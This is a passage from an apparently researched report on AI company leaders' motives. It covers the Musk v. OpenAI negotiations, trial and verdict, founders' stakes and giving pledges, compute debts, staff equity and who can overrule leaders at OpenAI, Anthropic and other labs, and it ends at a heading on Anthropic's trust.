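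In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its leading scientist, wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman about the "open" in the company's name. He said OpenAI should share less of its science as AI came closer, because someone unscrupulous with enough computers might use it to build an unsafe system, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Two months later Brockman drafted a vaguer version of this position for a magazine's fact-checker. OpenAI therefore did not hide that it might publish less, but Brockman's draft left out the recruiting motive.

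### 2017: the struggle for control

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they needed far more computing power. Sutskever estimated in July that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, and he wanted to increase OpenAI's stock of specialised chips from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. After a meeting that month, Brockman noted that Musk thought the non-profit had been right early on but might not be now. On 11 August an OpenAI system beat the world's best players in one-on-one games of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, and the founders began negotiating over a for-profit company.

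Shivon Zilis, who was a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, sent him a summary of Brockman's and Sutskever's concerns in late August. The two men could accept his control for the first two or three years, but they wanted an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI after that. They also worried that he would have too little time for the work. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company. In early September, messages between Brockman and Zilis described him as fairly firm on owning 50 to 60 per cent.

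Musk described the control he wanted in an email of 13 September. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. His influence would then fall to 25 per cent, the least he was comfortable with. He thought board votes were hardly ever decisive, and that if everyone else they had invited to join the board opposed them, "we should probably lose". Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the new OpenAI.

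On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that although he had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, he had shown them during the negotiations that "absolute control is extremely important to you". As an example, they recalled him saying he needed to be chief executive so everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, whether by Hassabis or anyone else. At the trial, in testimony quoted by AIChief, Brockman again said that no one person should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI".

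OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reports that Musk said he had been burned in the past by not having full control, and that he needed $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. It also says that when the founders discussed succession, he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI was Musk's opponent in court and published these recollections three months before the trial. If they are accurate, Musk wanted the money for a project of his own and wanted control partly because of earlier disputes. Neither reason has much to do with making AI safe.

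Musk's response to the letter is the strongest evidence that he wanted control. He ended the talks within minutes and stopped funding OpenAI until the others committed to stay, although he believed that Google would otherwise win. Someone who cared only about countering Google would have had good reason to accept a smaller role. But Musk also trusted himself more than the others, so he may have sought control because he thought it was the safest outcome. He gave a simpler reason at the time, that he would be a fool to provide "free funding" for them to create a start-up. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that he used almost the same words in court, testifying that he had given "$38 million of essentially free funding" to what became an $800 billion company.

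The letter also questioned Altman's motives. Brockman and Sutskever, who worked closely with him, wrote that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they also praised him for standing his ground on who would control AGI when they had been ready to avoid the subject. Altman replied briefly that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. Two days later, Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in the pair, found their behaviour childish at times and wanted ten days away to think.

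They also admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not challenged Musk over control: "we thought that our equity is good enough". This is better evidence about money than anything in Brockman's journal because, by their own account, money had changed a specific decision. But one can infer only so much from it, since they then did object, at the risk of losing both Musk and the deal, and offered to give up their equity if that would help them work with him.

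### Brockman's journal

Brockman wrote the most quoted line of the trial in an entry during the 2017 talks: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him about it on 4 May 2026. The Information reported that Molo first had Brockman confirm that his stake was now worth almost $30 billion, then repeatedly returned to that figure to suggest greed. Molo contrasted the stake with a founding document under which OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo also asked why Brockman had not donated most of that stake to OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

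Brockman answered that compensation was secondary to the mission and that in the entries he was trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life. The lines around the question partly support this. He wrote that this was their only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself whether Musk was the leader he would choose. The entry shows that he wanted to be very rich, but not how much he would have given up for it. He had a personal reason to prefer a for-profit company, because a non-profit salary would never have made him a billionaire. The need for expensive computers was another reason. Since both reasons favoured the same structure, his preference for it doesn't show which mattered more.

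Brockman's November 2017 entries raise the question of honesty. Musk had asked for two more board seats and for Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit, including a promise not to leave for some time. After a breakfast with Sutskever on 6 November, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp" (a public benefit corporation). He added that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they changed it three months later, "then it was a lie".

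Musk's lawyers presented these lines as proof of a secret plan. OpenAI says they show Brockman refusing to make a promise because he might not keep it. It also says that Musk and his staff knew of the preference for a for-profit, and that no one lied to him. OpenAI's reading fits the line about the lie well. It fits less well with another passage, in which Brockman imagined a "very nasty fight" and predicted that Musk would "correctly" accuse them of dishonesty, because they had hidden from him that they still hoped to set up a for-profit company that left him out. Brockman was describing something that might happen, but he thought the accusation would be fair.

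Brockman also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. Brockman said he wrote this while discussing whether to remove Musk from the board. The journalist Lopatto, reporting from the courtroom, summarised his testimony as saying that removing Musk had felt right for the mission but wrong personally, so he and Sutskever decided against it. If so, they put a personal scruple above what they thought the mission required. OpenAI created a for-profit arm without Musk 16 months later, but Musk had already left voluntarily.

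### 2018 and 2019: "billions per year"

In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion by selling a new digital currency. Musk initially supported the idea but rejected it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired at Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund the research from its car business. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever, calling it the only plan with any hope of matching Google. His fear of Google explains the proposal, but so does his position at Tesla, which would have gained a leading research team. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected that Tesla had a duty to maximise shareholder returns.

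Brockman's reply to Musk contains one of the clearest private statements of concern about safety in the record. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race to the finish. In the same email he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". On a call in September 2017, Musk had also told him that changing the structure must not cost them the moral high ground. Both men may have believed in the mission, but they also discussed how it helped them compete.

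Brockman wrote under the same heading that OpenAI must try its best to remain a non-profit. Less than three months earlier, he had written in his journal that he truly wanted the for-profit. OpenAI explains that the founders had agreed in the meantime to find out how much they could raise in donations. "Try our best" is consistent with that, but a reader who had not seen the journal would have taken it as a firmer commitment than it was.

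Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. Brockman testified at the trial that Musk's engagement had depended on how likely he thought success was. In December 2018 Musk wrote that, without a dramatic change, the probability of OpenAI being relevant next to Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI cites this email as evidence that he knew donations could not pay for the work. The email undermines any claim that OpenAI could have kept up with Google as a small charity. But the need for billions explains why investors received shares better than it explains why executives did. Competitors' salaries are part of the reason, at least for the research staff.

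In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Musk did not object to the plan, and after the news appeared he asked only for a clear statement that he had no financial interest in the new company. OpenAI offered him shares several times and he declined. If he had been trying to profit from OpenAI, he would probably have taken them, though he had just put its chances at zero and must have thought he was giving up little.

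Musk objected in October 2022, when he read that investors valued OpenAI at about $20 billion, and texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch". Altman agreed that it "feels bad", but said that OpenAI had needed too much capital to keep its old structure, and that a capped-profit company could still give AGI to humanity because its board could cancel all the shares if safety required it. He added that he had no equity. At the trial, Altman and his lawyers again argued that the founders had needed a for-profit to raise money and attract talented people, and he testified that they had opposed Musk's control because no single person should control AGI (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

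Musk's conduct from 2015 to 2019 is hard to reconcile with a principled objection to profit. He suggested a for-profit company at the start, registered one in 2017 and did not object to the 2019 structure. The company he registered and the one he sued differed mainly in who controlled them. His defenders can answer that they also differed in size, and that he had accepted a modest, capped business serving a charity rather than one worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

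### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. According to Capital Brief, the jury found that he had known of the conduct he complained about as far back as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

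No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's founders betrayed its mission or unjustly enriched themselves. The verdict form, reproduced by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to end the case without a trial, in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, but such an order means only that a trial is needed to settle disputed facts.

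Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be hard to win, because when Musk learned of the conduct is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. His lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*), and no ruling on it had been reported by early December. In July, Musk won an order that could lead the trial court to consider his separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

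Musk's reasons for suing were disputed. On its website, OpenAI attributes the suit to jealousy, regret at having left and a wish to derail a competitor, and Altman testified that Musk "did try to kill" the company. Musk sued the year after he founded xAI, which fits the competitive motive. But he asked that any damages, which most reports put at between $134 billion and $150 billion, go to the non-profit rather than to him. That makes personal enrichment an unlikely motive, though a victory would still have crippled his strongest competitor.

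### Selected extracts and interested witnesses

Some of the extracts the lawyers chose were misleading. Musk's filing quoted him as insisting in September 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In Brockman's full notes of the call, Musk was asking how to move from a non-profit to something essentially philanthropic that was also a company. OpenAI was right to publish the longer passage, but it too has released only parts of the journal and added its own emphasis. When authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright asked for the journal, the company called the request a "severe invasion of privacy", according to Law360. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished pages contain more about money or about safety.

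A journal also mixes settled views with passing ones. In his notes from 6 November, Brockman ranked a for-profit first, a well-funded non-profit second and quitting third. He also wanted Musk out, and recorded that Sutskever thought removing Musk would be immoral. People sometimes write down a temptation to talk themselves out of it. Brockman's later actions are better evidence of what he decided than any single line in the journal.

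People write emails more deliberately than journals, and some of the founders were careful about what they emailed. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather discuss fundraising and hardware in person than by email. Before answering the "bait and switch" text in 2022, he asked Zilis, who knew Musk well, for advice and sent her a draft. He prepared the reply with her help, although it reads like a spontaneous explanation to an old colleague.

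The witnesses were under oath, but they had a great deal to lose. Brockman was defending one of the largest individual stakes in OpenAI, Altman was defending his job, and Musk ran a competitor. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), a reporter who had followed two weeks of testimony reported seeing no conclusive evidence, and Gonzalez Rogers said the trial came down to whom the jurors believed. When Molo asked Altman whether he always told the truth, he replied that he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. The jurors decided only the question of timing, so their verdict does not show whom they believed about the rest.

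Comparing OpenAI's founders with other leaders is also difficult because no lawsuit has exposed the private papers of Amodei, Hassabis or Liang to the same extent. If Brockman looks more interested in money than they do, or Musk more interested in control, this may be partly because outsiders have read more of Brockman's and Musk's messages.

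## What the leaders own, owe and have promised to give away

Anthropic had to list the shares held by Amodei and its other founders when it applied to sell stock to the public in October 2026, and Brockman had to describe his holdings in court. The figures for the other leaders are less complete because OpenAI is a private company that publishes no accounts, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, does not disclose what it pays Hassabis.

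### The stakes

Anthropic's seven founders own almost equal stakes. The filing lists between 232 and 244 million shares for each of them, or about 1.4 per cent of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic from the start and is often called a co-founder, does not appear in the ownership table, so his stake is unknown.

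Brockman testified at the trial in May 2026 that he had put none of his own money into OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). His stake of nearly $30 billion was roughly 3.5 per cent of the company, which was then valued at $852 billion. The same percentage would be worth about $44 billion at the valuation Deutscher (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

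Altman is the exception, as OpenAI's board discussed giving him shares in 2024 but he received none when the company restructured in October 2025. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, summarises an interview recorded in September 2026 in which Altman confirmed that he still had no direct stake, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. A headline from August 2026 on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page put his net worth at $3.3 billion without any OpenAI equity.

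The figures for Musk and Zuckerberg below come mainly from their companies' filings and from Forbes, and some are more than a year old.

| Leader | Stake or pay | Value and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 232 to 244 million shares each, September 2026 (Lichtenberg) | about $20 billion each at the listing price, November 2026 (CBS News) |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI shares, number undisclosed | nearly $30 billion, May 2026 (Associated Press) |
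| Sam Altman | no direct OpenAI shares; many outside investments | $3.3 billion net worth, August 2026 (Fortune) |
| Elon Musk | about 42 per cent of SpaceX before it merged with xAI; about 13 per cent of Tesla; a Tesla award of up to 424 million more shares | the award alone could reach about $1 trillion if Tesla meets every target set in November 2025 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | about 13 per cent of Meta; a salary of $1 a year | about $216 billion net worth, March 2025 (Forbes) |
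| Demis Hassabis | pay as an executive of Alphabet | undisclosed |
| Liang Wenfeng | a controlling stake in DeepSeek | about $3 billion of his own money invested in June 2026 |

These leaders' wealth depends on AI to very different degrees. Almost all the known wealth of Brockman and of Anthropic's founders is in the AI company each helped found. Zuckerberg's comes from Meta, which makes its money from advertising, and he would still be one of the richest people in the world if it never built AGI. Hassabis already made a fortune when Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. The value of any Alphabet shares he now receives depends on search and advertising as well as his own work, so he probably gains less from releasing a particular model early than a founder who owns part of a pure AI company.

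Musk's award from Tesla directly rewards progress in AI. To earn all of it, he has to raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet operating targets that include delivering a million humanoid robots and putting a million driverless taxis into service. He also has a stake in more than one side of some deals. Tesla agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI, which he controlled. SpaceXAI also rents computing power to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), so Musk earns money when a rival he distrusts expands. Similarly, Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, while Hassabis competes with Anthropic.

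### Altman's outside investments

Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, which removes the conflict of interest that comes from gaining when the company does well. He still has another conflict, because a chief executive who owns shares in his company's suppliers and partners can gain when the company overpays them.

Altman has invested in hundreds of companies, several of which have dealt with OpenAI. In 2021 he put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and OpenAI later held talks about buying power from it. He chaired Oklo, which designs small nuclear reactors, until April 2025, when he stepped down to make it easier for Oklo to do business with AI companies, including OpenAI. He and entities connected with him owned nearly 9 per cent of the discussion site Reddit when it went public in March 2024. Two months later OpenAI agreed to pay Reddit for its content. OpenAI said its chief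 operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded to connect brains to computers.

Independent approval of such deals makes it less likely that Altman can use OpenAI to enrich himself, but it does little about his financial interest in the growth of the whole industry. His portfolio includes energy companies, which become more valuable if AI needs more electricity, whichever company builds the models. This interest is much smaller than Brockman's interest in OpenAI.

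Altman provided the $180 million that started Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to healthy human life, and OpenAI has built a model to help the company redesign proteins. Altman's use of his own money is better evidence of a wish to live longer than Hassabis's general interest in curing disease, but it doesn't show that this wish affects how fast Altman develops AI.

In the interview, Altman said he used to be very motivated by money but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. He regretted not taking shares, because most people found his refusal hard to believe and trusted him less for it. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and that he wanted to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. He also promised that OpenAI would put its mission first after going public, even if the share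 price "falls a lot". Altman has less money at stake in that promise than Brockman, who could lose billions.

Comparing Altman and Brockman is the closest thing to a test of how owning shares affects a leader. They run the same company and face the same competitors, but Brockman has a stake worth tens of billions of dollars and Altman has almost none. If such a stake were the main reason for going fast, Altman should have been more cautious than Brockman, and little in the public record suggests that he was. This is evidence against the idea that a leader needs a large stake to race, but Brockman's stake may still influence him, since Altman may have gone just as fast for other reasons.

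### What the Anthropic founders' shares are worth

Anthropic set the price of its shares at $83, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, and Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) gives the same price from the final prospectus. A founder with 240 million shares therefore had:

240 million × $83 = $19.9 billion.

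If that founder gives away 80 per cent of the shares, $15.9 billion goes to charity and about $4 billion remains. Each $1 rise in the share price adds $240 million to the value of the holding, and the founder would keep $48 million of that.

This wealth can change by billions in a few days, so a figure for a leader's net worth means little without its date. The first public trade, on 19 November, was at $111.50, and by 24 November the price had fallen to $81.91. Novaknown calculates that each founder's remaining shares lost about $7 billion on paper between those dates. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders* put each founder's wealth at about $24 billion when the price was higher.

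The founders also sold about 3.4 million shares each, for roughly $280 million apiece and $1.96 billion in total. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, presents the sales as a bad sign, though he grants that it is impossible to determine the founders' motives. The timing gives little reason for suspicion, because they sold at the listing price before public trading began and so were not escaping a fall already under way. Amodei also kept more than 98 per cent of his shares. But a founder who was sure the price would rise would expect to make more by holding, so the sales suggest at least an ordinary wish for some cash. The proceeds will probably keep each of them rich for life even if Anthropic fails.

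### The 80 per cent pledge

Amodei set out the founders' pledge in an essay in January 2026. He worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and argued that people who grow rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic effects. Anthropic repeated the pledge in its filing, saying each founder will dedicate 80 per cent of their personal equity to philanthropic causes.

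Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that Anthropic describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients still uncertain. A founder could give to an existing charity, their own private foundation or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity. Donors to such a fund permanently give up ownership of the money and usually get the tax deduction at once, but they can wait years before recommending where it should go. The founders could also give away almost all their shares and keep their say over the company. Each needs to retain only 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they held at the listing to keep helping decide how the founders' controlling share votes.

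The founders' promise to give is weak evidence of their intentions because they can withdraw it. Breaking it would embarrass them, perhaps considerably now that it appears in a document investors have read, but no court would make them give. The shares they have already transferred are stronger evidence. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, and he no longer owns them, although he still votes them. At $83 they were worth about $380 million, more than he received for the shares he sold at the listing. They are also less than 2 per cent of the total listed under his name, so nearly all of his pledge remains unfulfilled.

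Other leaders have made similar promises. Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman have all signed the Giving Pledge, a public commitment by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. It has no legal force either. In December 2015, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, went further and promised 99 per cent of their Facebook shares over their lifetimes. They chose to give through the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a limited liability company that can invest for profit and spend money on politics much more freely than an ordinary foundation can.

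Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. He has given billions of dollars in Tesla shares to his own foundation, but the New York Times reported in 2024 that the foundation had fallen $421 million short of the amount US tax rules required it to give away for 2023. A donor can therefore transfer a large sum to a foundation and keep a great deal of influence over the money for years, while little of it reaches other people. The Anthropic founders have pledged more than the Giving Pledge asks for, but their pledge permits the same delay.

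The companies have also set aside shares for public purposes. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund, which may support non-profits or directly pay groups of people affected by AI. At the listing price the fund was worth about $70 billion. All of Anthropic's shareholders shared the cost, and the founders bore only about a tenth of it. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants in 2025.

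These arrangements change who receives the money, but the amount still depends just as much on the company's success. A founder who has promised $16 billion to medical research can sincerely want the share price to rise for the researchers' sake. Whether he will take fewer risks than a founder who expects to keep everything depends on how much he values the last few billion. The OpenAI Foundation has the same difficulty, because making OpenAI slow down could sharply reduce the value of its own endowment.

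### What the companies owe

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the computing power their frontier models need, and they have to order it years before they know how much they will earn from it. Their debts to suppliers now put far more pressure on them to grow than any one leader's shares could.

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases from Anthropic's October filing. In the amended filing of 10 November, leases and promises to buy computing services totalled $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic expects nearly all of the rest to fall due between 2031 and 2045.

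Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would take in $68 billion over the next year, slightly less than its commitments for the same period. By the end of 2030 it would have taken in about $289 billion, against commitments of $451.6 billion. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand before the listing, which brought in another $79 billion. With that money Anthropic could just about pay its commitments, but it would have less than $50 billion left for salaries and everything else over more than four years. It can therefore survive a period of slow growth, but it cannot meet all its commitments if growth stops for long.

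OpenAI is harder to assess because it has no public filing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion in OpenAI's signed contracts in mid-November, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. This total takes contracts at face value, including some maximum amounts that OpenAI may never have to pay. Separately, the amount OpenAI tells investors it plans to spend on computing rose from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

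The cancellation terms matter as much as the totals. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) breaks the sum down by supplier. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as impossible to cancel except in cases such as a serious breach by the supplier, and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. For most of OpenAI's contracts, neither company involved has disclosed the terms, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has more freedom to cut back than Anthropic.

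Anthropic's customers have made far weaker commitments. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June it had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales. In the passage of its filing that Kahn quotes, Anthropic wrote that to meet its own commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

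If Anthropic alone stopped training more capable models for a year, it would still earn money from its existing models at first. Once a competitor released something better, customers who could leave at short notice would start leaving, while most of the bills from Google, Amazon and Microsoft would stay the same. The share price would probably fall too, and raising more money would become harder. A chief executive who cared only about safety would face these consequences just as one who cared only about money would, and so would any plausible successor. By the replacement test, this makes the current leader's motives matter less.

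However, Anthropic's contracts oblige it to pay for computers, not to train ever more powerful models on them. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. During a pause it could use some of the research capacity to serve more customers or to study safety. Most of the damage from a pause would come from competitors overtaking it, which they could not do if they had paused too. The contracts therefore make it much more expensive to slow down alone than to slow down together. Besides any reason he has to distrust his rivals, this gives Amodei a financial reason to slow down only if everyone else does.

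The leaders also chose these debts. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that a company risks losing customers to rivals if it orders too little computing power and being unable to pay if it orders too much. He said that Anthropic planned around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile of the growth it thought possible, so that it could meet its obligations if demand disappointed. That plan gives less protection if the company itself chooses a long pause, because growth might then fall below even the pessimistic forecast. A leader who expected to want such a pause could have signed shorter contracts or paid extra for the right to cancel. Amodei did neither, which is some evidence about his priorities, though he may have believed that no supplier would build data centres on those terms.

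The pressure is weaker at companies with other income. Meta had $65.2 billion in signed computing contracts according to the same tracker, and it earned about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising. It also builds its own data centres, so its contracts understate what it has spent. But Meta and Google could both stop training new models and still pay their suppliers. If they race as hard as Anthropic and OpenAI do, debt cannot be the main explanation.

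Suppliers have come to depend on growth too. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 because other companies build the data centres and borrow against its promise to pay (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Oracle sold shares and bonds in November to finance its work for OpenAI (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026). A sudden slowdown would hurt these companies and their lenders, so they would have good reason to lobby against it.

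### The staff's shares

Frontier companies pay their researchers and engineers partly in shares, so many people besides the leaders gain when these companies grow. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, names early employees among those who gained enormous fortunes from the listing.

Anthropic's rules for selling shares indicate how much its employees and other insiders hold. The company let insiders other than the founders, including employees and consultants, sell 10 per cent of their restricted shares from the first trade. Novaknown puts the maximum at 315 million shares, which implies a total of about 3.15 billion, worth some $260 billion at the listing price and nearly twice what the seven founders own together. Employees may sell another 35 per cent after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, while the founders must wait about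 180 days from the listing before they can sell 29 per cent of theirs. So for several months, thousands of people who build and test Anthropic's models will have a strong personal interest in good news about the company.

OpenAI's staff could sell shares without a public listing. In October 2025 current and former employees sold investors about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Such sales turn shares into money staff can spend, and each new sale usually requires investors who expect further growth. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it put in doubt an almost complete employee share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. The share sale cannot explain their revolt by itself, because many admired him or thought the board had behaved badly, but few had a financial reason to support the board.

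Shares may also affect who stays. An employee who thinks the company is moving too fast has to weigh leaving against losing unvested shares, which become theirs only if they stay. Some have accepted that loss to speak freely. Others may stay and say less, in which case the leader hears fewer objections than the staff have.

Employees can use their wealth to counter the same incentive. Amodei wrote in his January essay that Anthropic's staff had pledged to donate shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their gifts. Someone who has sold enough shares to retire can also afford to resign in protest, though six months before the sale the same person may have had good reason to keep quiet.

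## Who can overrule a leader

How far a leader's motives shape a company's products depends on whether anyone with different motives can overrule him. OpenAI's directors answer to a foundation, and most of Anthropic's answer to a trust. At Meta and SpaceX, the leader can outvote all the other shareholders combined. But legal power is not always enough, because a company also depends on employees, investors and suppliers of computing power, who can threaten to leave.

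### What a public purpose changes in law

The directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, must ultimately serve its shareholders. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports an example from the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis. When Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, he offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. Even if the directors had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate, their duty to shareholders would have required them to sell. The directors of a public benefit corporation may turn down such an offer.

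Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation have wide freedom in balancing profit against the company's public purpose. A court will accept almost any balance if the directors informed themselves and had no personal interest in the decision. Public benefit status therefore protects a cautious leader from investors who would sue over lost profits, but it does little to restrain a reckless one.

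Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2 per cent, which would cost $25 billion at its November 2026 valuation. Someone who owns no shares can sue over an injury that a model caused, but not over the company's neglect of humanity's interests.

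A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a simple majority of votes to do this. Musk founded xAI in Nevada as a public benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its public purpose.

The table leaves out governments, which can restrict any of these companies by law.

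| Company | Who can dismiss the leader | Who can stop a training run or a release | Who can sue if the company ignores a public purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | the board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove | Altman or the board; a committee of the Foundation can halt a release | holders of 2 per cent of the shares; the attorneys general of California and Delaware |
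| Anthropic | the board, with four of seven seats filled by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Amodei or the board; the trust only by changing its directors | holders of $2 million in shares |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai | Hassabis, Pichai or Alphabet's board | nobody, as Alphabet has no binding public purpose |
| Meta | nobody against Zuckerberg's votes | Zuckerberg | nobody, for the same reason |
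| SpaceX | nobody against Musk's votes | Musk | nobody, for the same reason |
| DeepSeek | probably nobody but Liang, though few documents are public | Liang | nobody, as far as is known |

### OpenAI's foundation

Until October 2025 the board of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the capped-profit company directly. A restructuring that month removed the profit cap and turned the non-profit into the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation's power comes from special shares that let it appoint and remove all the company's directors, however small its stake becomes.

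The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before allowing OpenAI's restructuring. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. No other frontier company has given a body outside its management such a specific power to stop a product.

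But the people who hold these powers are not very independent of the company. When the new structure began, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The Foundation could in theory replace directors who neglected the mission, but most of its board members would be judging their own decisions.

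The conditions may not last either. According to a Fortune article (2026) on a paper by the Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to list its shares at a reasonable price.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

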